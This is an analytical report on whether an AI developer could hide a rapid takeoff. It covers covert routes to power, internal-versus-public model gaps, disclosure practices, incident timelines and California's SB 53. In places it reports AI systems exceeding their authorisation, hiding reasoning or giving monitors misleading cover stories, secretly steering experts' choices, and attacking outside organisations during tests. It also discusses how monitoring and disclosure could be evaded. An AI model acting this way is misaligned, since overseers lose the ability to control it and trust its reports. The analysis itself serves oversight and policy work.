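**Cyber operations** are the most plausible route to power for a hidden leader. They need little besides computers, and an intruder can stay inside a network for a long time before doing damage. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, so a developer might have this option early.

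In computer security, AI can help defenders as quickly as it helps attackers. Secrecy would weaken that protection, because defenders can't use a model they don't know about and may see no urgent need to prepare for it. But the developer couldn't be sure an attack would work until it tried, and a failed attempt could expose the whole project. To gain a decisive advantage, it would also need to disable a nuclear state's ability to retaliate or persuade its leaders not to retaliate, which is far harder than stealing files.

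**Persuasion** could also be hidden. Chan and colleagues worry that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to influence key decision-makers. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic researchers in which experts made judgements about research while working with AI agents. In 86 percent of cases, the experts chose the option that their agent was secretly promoting. A general deciding whether to give up control of an army would have other advisers and much more reason to be suspicious. A developer hiding its lead might have more success with smaller requests, such as delaying an inspection or changing a law.

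The developer can also do **research** without attracting attention, since the results exist only on its own computers. It might design a new weapon or find a way to track submarines. But neither would give the developer power over anyone until somebody built the weapon or the sensors.

**Financial gains** are harder to hide as they grow. If a developer started with $1 billion and somehow doubled it every month by using its AI to trade, it would have $16 billion after four months, less than half the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Trading on that scale could move prices and attract banks' and regulators' attention. Money also gives its owner little power until they spend it on something other people can see.

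Factories, drones and missiles need land, materials and workers, so satellites and suppliers would reveal them, just as they reveal large data centres. A state might build some weapons in secret, as the United States did with stealth aircraft, but building enough to defeat a major power would take years.

A hidden lead can therefore become decisive only if the developer has either a very large speed-up or a way to gain power that rivals won't notice until it is complete. With a large enough speed-up, its AI might become so much better than anyone else's that rivals couldn't stop it even after they saw the factories going up.

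At the invented leak rate of 5 percent a week used earlier, and with research going ten times as fast as normal, the break-in in the table would have about a 43 percent chance of staying secret to the end. At twice the normal speed, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, the project would take 11 months and the chance would fall to about 9 percent. A rival four months behind would also have seven months left to develop the same abilities, even if it never discovered the secret.

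## How far ahead of public models are the ones developers keep?

The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and the best one the public can use. Release dates don't show how long a developer has had a model, but developers sometimes publish the date their own staff began using it, which lets outsiders measure part of the gap. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and decided not to release to the public.

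### From first use to release

Anthropic saw early signs of unusual ability while training Mythos Preview. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it checked a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, dates the start of internal use to 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work.

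The public learned about Claude Mythos in late March, when a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft blog posts about the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing the model with selected customers, and it published the system card on 7 April.

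OpenAI discussed GPT-6 Astra publicly before releasing it. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began giving selected organisations access and promised paying users access within days, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

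OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the news that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

All the dates in the table are in 2026.

| Model | First known internal use | First known public mention | Access for selected outsiders | General release |
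|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Late March, through a leak | By late March | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (two versions of one model) | Unknown | By 9 June | 9 June (Mythos 5) | 9 June (Fable 5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August | By 7 August | 3 September | Promised within days of 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | By 28 September | None known | Planned for October, then shelved |

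Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about a month before the leak and for 42 days before the official announcement. The public waited 105 days for anything comparable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that make it suitable for general use. Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on security tests, so Fable 5 gave the public roughly the same class of model as Mythos Preview.

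OpenAI first rolled out Astra 27 days after its warning. The gap was at least that long, because OpenAI already had the model when it gave the warning. The gap for GPT-6.1 Astra can't be measured because it has no release date.

Kokotajlo guessed for the AI Futures Project that developers would announce a capability three to nine months after reaching it. The delay for Mythos Preview was less than half his minimum, counting from when Anthropic's staff started using an early version. But a model can have a capability before most staff are allowed to try it. To fit even the low end of his range, Mythos Preview would have needed its abilities by about 7 January, seven weeks before that internal use began. That is possible, but nothing Anthropic has published shows it.

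Anthropic announced Mythos Preview sooner than Kokotajlo would have expected, but didn't release it to the public. So the delay before an announcement can be very different from the delay before a release. One model isn't enough to refute Kokotajlo's guess about what is typical, and he expected companies to stay silent for longer once they had AGI.

### Why the gap is larger than one delay

A company keeps developing new models while it waits to release a finished one. Suppose it finishes a new model every three months and releases each one four months after finishing it. Just after a release, the company has had the public's best model for four months. Just before the next release, it has had that model for seven months and has finished two better ones. Someone who looked only at the four-month delay would underestimate the gap most of the time.

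Models also improve more in a month than they used to. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If so, the 105 days between internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 equal about seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

Even when a company releases a model, the public may not get all the capabilities the company has. Fable 5 has filters that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic reports that this makes Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks. Another filter sends requests about building frontier AI, such as designing the systems that train it, to an Opus model.

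These restrictions apply to some of the abilities that would matter most in a hidden takeoff. On 9 June, nearly the full model was available to a student writing an essay but not to a rival company that wanted help training its next AI. A single figure for the gap between internal and public models would not show this difference.

### What employees told Axios

Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from anonymous sources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones.

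Recent advances in mathematics, science, computer security and AI research had shocked researchers, though the models had not surpassed people across nearly all fields. In internal tests, staff had found the models difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Some sources thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. A company that did this could still sell products built with its best model, for example to businesses or scientists, without letting customers use the full model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that testing and using models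 internally would also carry risks.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. It had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and said it might hold back again even to its own disadvantage. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones.

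The article gives no test scores for the unreleased models, no dates on which staff began using them, no estimate in months of how far ahead they are, and no count of the sources who held each view. An employee who had watched an internal model solve a problem that the public one couldn't might call the internal model "far more powerful" whether it was three months or a year ahead.

Some of the sources feared that executives would put profits before safety, which gave them a reason to stress the danger. Their companies may also like customers and investors to expect something remarkable. Still, so many people giving broadly the same account is good evidence that a substantial gap exists, though we can infer little about its size.

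One account suggests that employees became worried well before November. According to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI laboratories had started to shift in June. He attributed this to more persistent models and growing abilities in internal tests. If he is right, a detailed account of the concern took about five months to reach the public, but he was describing personal conversations that nobody else can check.

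### Mathematics from unreleased models

Both companies have published mathematics by models that the public can't use. The first result, published in August 2026, concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* attributes it to "an unreleased research version" of Claude. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model raised a known lower bound related to the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, after 650 failed ideas.

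Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and the company sent it to two outside experts. Another employee and Claude also wrote the result in Lean, a proof-checking system. Anthropic reported that this version passed a standard validation tool. The company didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The company used a non-public version of its tools, running 10,000 AI systems and spending $15 million, according to a Guardian report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Two months later, the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it, according to AFP's *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve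 167-year-old maths mystery*.

OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts from the same model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, which a sceptical mathematician can run. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that it could take some time to confirm the solutions. The number of correct and interesting results may therefore be much smaller than 722.

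On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks. He published 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Mathematicians checked this result unusually quickly. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, the next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had run several independent checkers on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

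A computer can also correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement, so the checkers used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. They found that the two matched, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Some of his additional checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

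The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof is almost certainly correct, but hardly anyone can yet explain why it works. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, expected the path to "a place of real understanding" to be long and difficult, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

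### What the proofs reveal about the gap

It is hard to say how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's work. Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The technique used in that proof fails for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

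Nobody has published a fair comparison, in which a public model gets the same problem, six weeks, similar computing power and an equally able mathematician. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million, which suggests that some of the difference may be due to budget. A developer can run a model on a scale that few customers would pay for, so it could do more than the public can even if both used the same weights.

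The dates give a minimum for how long Anthropic kept its research model unreleased. Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out, but Mills identifies it as an unreleased research version. If Alpöge used it throughout the six weeks before he found the proof on 15 November, Anthropic had it by early October, at least seven weeks before the Axios report. If it was also the model behind the August paper, the minimum rises to 12 weeks. Both minimums are consistent with the 15 weeks between internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

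The proof surprised people who follow the subject closely. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. In October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. By then Anthropic had published its August result and OpenAI had announced its work on Navier–Stokes. Outsiders can evidently see impressive results from a developer's unreleased models and still have a poor idea of what will come next. Some of the surprise may also be due to luck, since even the developer can't know in advance which famous problem its models will solve.

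Alpöge also waited five days to announce his proof, a historic result that some of Anthropic's leaders already knew about. He found it on a Sunday night, asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, and published it on Friday, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" but didn't explain it. He may have meant the legal limits on publicity that companies face while they sell shares.

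### Safety or strategy?

These companies are withholding their models but not hiding that they exist. Anthropic confirmed the Mythos leak, and the leaked documents were drafts it was considering publishing. OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability before anyone outside the company could buy access. The stated or reported reason for withholding Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra was safety. Rivals and governments may still not know exactly how capable the models are.

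The practice goes beyond these cases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers released several models only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026.

Withholding models would nevertheless make concealment easier. Suppose a company says in January that it has a model too dangerous to release, and by March this model has helped build another that is ten times better at AI research. The January statement is still true, so the company could hide the new model by saying nothing more. It has no customers using either model who might notice the change, and people are used to hearing that it has a powerful unreleased model.

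Developers also usually publish a model's test results when they release it. If they stopped releasing their best models, they would need another reason to publish. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale, but it had never done so before, and a company with something to hide could easily decide not to do the same.

A sincere concern for safety and a wish to stay ahead can lead a company to do the same thing. Anthropic said it filtered frontier AI work in Fable 5 because Claude might help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. A company that cared only about its lead would want the same filter, because it denies competitors the help that Anthropic's own researchers get. Cost was another reason for the slow release of Mythos, according to leaked drafts reported by The Decoder. The model was very expensive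 to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient first.

How a company uses a withheld model internally would be better evidence of its motives. Mythos Preview's hacking skills are most dangerous in the hands of criminals, so it made sense for Anthropic to keep using the model while withholding it from the public. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra is different, because a model that exceeds its authority is dangerous inside the company too. If OpenAI shelved the release for that reason but used thousands of copies to develop its next model, OpenAI would look more like a company protecting its lead. Outsiders can seldom see enough of a company's internal work to apply this test.

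### Models nobody has heard of

Any estimate of the gap relies on models that somebody has revealed and misses any that stayed hidden, as is also true of secret aircraft. The gap is also hard to measure for models that are known but unreleased, because it is still growing.

For example, suppose a company has released three models after delays of two, three and four months, an average of three months. It has also kept a fourth, publicly known model unreleased for eight months so far. Including that one raises the average to at least 4.25 months. If the company has also hidden a fifth model for a year, the true average is at least 5.8 months, but no outsider could calculate it. GPT-6.1 Astra and the research version of Claude resemble the fourth model. Leaving them out because they have no release date would make the gap look smaller than it is.

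The Axios sources give some reason to doubt that either company has kept a model entirely secret for very long, since people willing to discuss the known models might have mentioned it. They are less reassuring about a model that only 30 people knew of, or one that a company had finished a few weeks earlier, and a hard takeoff might involve such a model. Mythos Preview was in wide use inside Anthropic for about a month before the public learned of it, and the news came out then only because of a wrong setting.

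## What do AI developers disclose, and what do they hold back?

To hide a takeoff, a company would have to hide the model, how it built the model, how much research the model was doing and any accidents it caused, and its staff would have to keep quiet about all of this. AI developers already guard their methods closely, but in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research AI does, which are among the figures outsiders would most want to see during a takeoff.

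### Methods

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. Three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's size and described the sources of its training data.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A hard takeoff would take less time than that, so if DeepMind's researchers wrote up the crucial discovery on the first day, their paper would appear after the takeoff had ended. The delay keeps methods secret, but it doesn't stop DeepMind from telling everyone what its AI can do.

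*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. A company can earn a point on each of 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports. For six that didn't, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they gathered the information themselves.

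AI companies' average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2025 scores were still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported them.

Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and each company revealed new information on an average of about 16 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy.

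The actions of individual companies are better evidence of a retreat from disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent a year earlier. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

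Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a hidden takeoff. The index covers a company's flagship model, and the company could answer every question about it while hiding a better one. A few indicators are more relevant, such as how a company divides its computing power among its teams. But Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about computing power, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle overall. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

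### How much of the research does AI do?

Outsiders can test a public model, but they can't tell from the results how much it speeds up its developer's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges this and concludes that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its name for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal the previous autumn and had itself decided what counted as meeting it.

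The post gives figures for mid-August. OpenAI's research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day worked by a person. Until June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage each used more than $7,000 worth.

These figures measure activity, and OpenAI cautions that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much. Agents did very little high-level planning. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

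An outsider could learn little from a company's total computing use. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved to other models, whose use rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A company could just as easily move that much computing power to a secret model, and an observer who saw only the total would hardly notice.

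Anthropic published figures on its own use of AI on 17 September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes AL4 as AI "leading" the work. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

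The jump to 26 percent may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because a small improvement can carry many tasks over a threshold. Suppose a task counts as led by Claude if Claude needs help at most once, and Claude needed help three times per task in February and once in August. The index would rise from zero to 100 percent, although Claude still needed help with every task.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate Claude model rated how much Claude contributed. If Claude consistently overestimates its own contribution, the index is too high.

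Anthropic also published figures on supervision and safety work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 a week reached a person. In one July week, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work.

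A company can publish an accurate number and still draw too comforting a conclusion from it. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise its staff's productivity about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, which would imply a requirement of about 40 times if the fourfold figure in the title were right. Redwood's author guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers' work about five times as fast. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That fits Redwood's guess better, although nobody has measured the staff's productivity reliably.

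Both companies say they want the public to be able to follow AI development, and OpenAI wants the law to require such reports from all developers. Rules that bound competitors would need a common way to measure progress, so a company that sincerely wanted such rules would have good reason to publish first.

The figures also make good advertising. Both companies sell the AI agents whose work they were describing, and Anthropic was two months from its stock market debut. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026) also asks whether OpenAI's announcement was a smokescreen, because it came a few days after the company's agents took over a German programming forum. But in the post, OpenAI discusses its earlier break-in at Hugging Face and admits that it doesn't know how to reach fully automated AI research safely, which a pure advertisement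 would probably have left out.

### Pachocki's figures

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that AI companies usually treat as trade secrets. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the best way to follow AI progress is to measure how well models predict text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and code.

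A model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens in the test and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower score is better. OpenAI tests its models on company code that it keeps out of their training data.

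The scores are easier to interpret as e^−L, the average (strictly, the geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token. The middle column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
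| 0.76 | 47% | An internal model that produced groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative" abilities that he can't yet specify |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on this score and other measures, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. If he is right, falling scores might be an early sign of a takeoff.

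A takeoff could also begin without much change in these scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models to reason after pretraining, and an observer who relied on log-perplexity would have missed it.

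Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how the company took its measurements.

Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The graph includes a model more advanced than GPT-6.2, which was among the company's best public models, so OpenAI revealed something about how capable an internal model was before releasing it. Kokotajlo, who expects companies to hide a takeoff, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic.

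But self-interest could also explain the essay. OpenAI's figures may impress investors if it leads in pretraining, and a common limit would hold back the companies ahead of it if it doesn't. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, so OpenAI has not yet agreed to give anything up. When Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* appeared, no comparable figures from other companies were available. Rivals would show that they took the proposal seriously if they responded with their own scores.

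### Accidents

A company that reports an accident late may have known about it and said nothing, or may have learned of it late. Likewise, a company might fail to disclose a takeoff because it hasn't noticed it, not because it is hiding it.

The table gives three 2026 cases in which AI agents attacked, or tried to attack, outside organisations during tests. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and related press reports, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the attempts that AI agents made on Epoch AI's website while Trajectory Labs was testing them.

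| Target | When it happened | When those running the agents knew | Public report | Time from event to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3–5 days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Epoch AI's website | October | By 13 November | 13 November, by Epoch AI | 13–43 days |

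Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI was late at first because it didn't know. It published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery. METR and Redwood Research published their own accounts the same day, and METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Reconstructing the actions of so many agents takes time, so the 37 days aren't necessarily a sign of reluctance, but a five-week takeoff could run from start to finish during a delay of that length.

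Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach at least 91 days after it happened. The company had set up the tests incorrectly and hadn't meant its models to reach real organisations, so it may have discovered the breach late. The dates of the breaches and the announcement don't show how much of the delay came after Anthropic knew.

Hugging Face and Epoch AI were both targets, and both published their own reports. A company has less control over news that an outsider can also announce. If an AI harmed only its developer's systems, no outside victim could reveal it. OpenAI's September post disclosed one such problem, in which agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. During a takeoff, the most important events might all happen inside the company.

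### What employees may say

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company or mention that promise. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman apologised after the report. OpenAI then removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

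Former employees still had to protect confidential information. They could call OpenAI reckless but couldn't necessarily reveal an unreleased model's test results, which would do much more to expose a takeoff. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

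By 2026 some employees were openly criticising their companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). According to NDTV, he left before earning his shares. Anthropic's head of alignment, who stayed, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

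Neither statement revealed what a particular unreleased model could do. For that, the public depended on the anonymous employees who spoke to Mills. Several of them also thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Employees who fear punishment can warn the public in general terms under their own names, or they can give details anonymously, which outsiders can't easily check.

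### Developers that publish less

The companies most likely to have a takeoff are less transparent than the top group on the transparency index. That group consists of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95. Among companies closer to the frontier, DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14.

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored poorly even though they had released model weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can study such a model in detail without knowing how its developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that a common definition of open source requires. Releasing weights also reveals nothing about a developer's unreleased models, so DeepSeek could publish every model it sells and still keep a better one for research.

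xAI's score tells us little about its intentions, because a company may ignore a university survey simply because it doesn't care about it. But outsiders start with less information about such a company, so they would find it harder to notice a change.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, could be harder still to follow. It announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Until then, a company that keeps to this plan has no flagship model for researchers to score, no customers to notice a slower service, and no regular releases whose delay would be noticed. If OpenAI said nothing about its research for six months, people would ask why, but they would learn little from the same silence at Safe Superintelligence.

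### Good news, bad news and a takeoff

AI companies seem to publish good news faster than bad. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis five days after he found it, and OpenAI published its mid-August research figures about three weeks later. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face took 37 days, and Anthropic's first breach did not become public for at least three months. These are only a few cases, though, and after an accident a company may have to find the cause, repair the damage and warn the victims before it publishes a full account.

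It is also hard to say whether a takeoff would be good or bad news, since it might delight investors and alarm governments. OpenAI's August warning that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking was partly good news, because such a model is also very capable. The company published the warning on the same day it restricted work on the model.

OpenAI risked less with that announcement than it would by announcing a takeoff. Rivals had strong models too, so the news gave them little reason to change course, and OpenAI could still hope to sell Astra within weeks. A developer in a takeoff might have a much larger lead to protect and far more reason to fear government intervention. Its past openness would be some evidence about its leaders' habits, but those habits formed when openness was less risky.

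Regular reports could make a long acceleration harder to hide. Once outsiders expect new figures, a company that wants to keep the secret has to stop publishing or publish something misleading, and either could arouse suspicion. But the reports would have to come often to catch a short takeoff. OpenAI published its second set of research figures on 18 November, 73 days after the first. With a gap that long, an eight-week takeoff could begin the day after one report and end more than two weeks before the next.

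METR's review of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, which is also longer than such a takeoff. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work. METR therefore had less reason than Anthropic to make the results look good, but Anthropic still decided what METR could publish. Anthropic now plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's. They might notice a takeoff within days if the company let them see the model responsible.

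## Would current laws and commitments bring a hidden takeoff to light?

Suppose a Californian AI company finds in December 2026 that a new internal model has made its research five times as fast. The company sells older models around the world but releases nothing new. The new model stays on the company's own computers and harms nobody. In eight weeks, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in forty. Would any law or promise have required it to tell someone?

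California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Only California's law was in force in December 2026.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies most of its rules to "large frontier developers". These are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it. But the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the company in the example does not have to publish a report. OpenBrain uses much the same loophole in *AI 2027*.

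SB 53 has separate rules for internal use, which require a large developer to publish a framework, or general safety plan, that covers catastrophic risks from its use of its own models. Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and the public can't get them through a records request.

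The summary might not mention the speed-up. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. Faster research alone doesn't meet this definition. A conscientious company might explain its worry that a model doing most of its research could escape control. But because the Act doesn't list what a summary must contain, another company could write that the risk remained low and leave out the speed-up.

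The summary might also arrive too late. If an eight-week takeoff starts at a random point in a 13-week reporting cycle, the chance that a summary falls due before it ends is about 62 percent. If the authorities need five weeks to respond, as in earlier examples, the summary has to arrive in the first three weeks, and the chance falls to 23 percent. The company can also choose a different schedule, as long as it is "reasonable".

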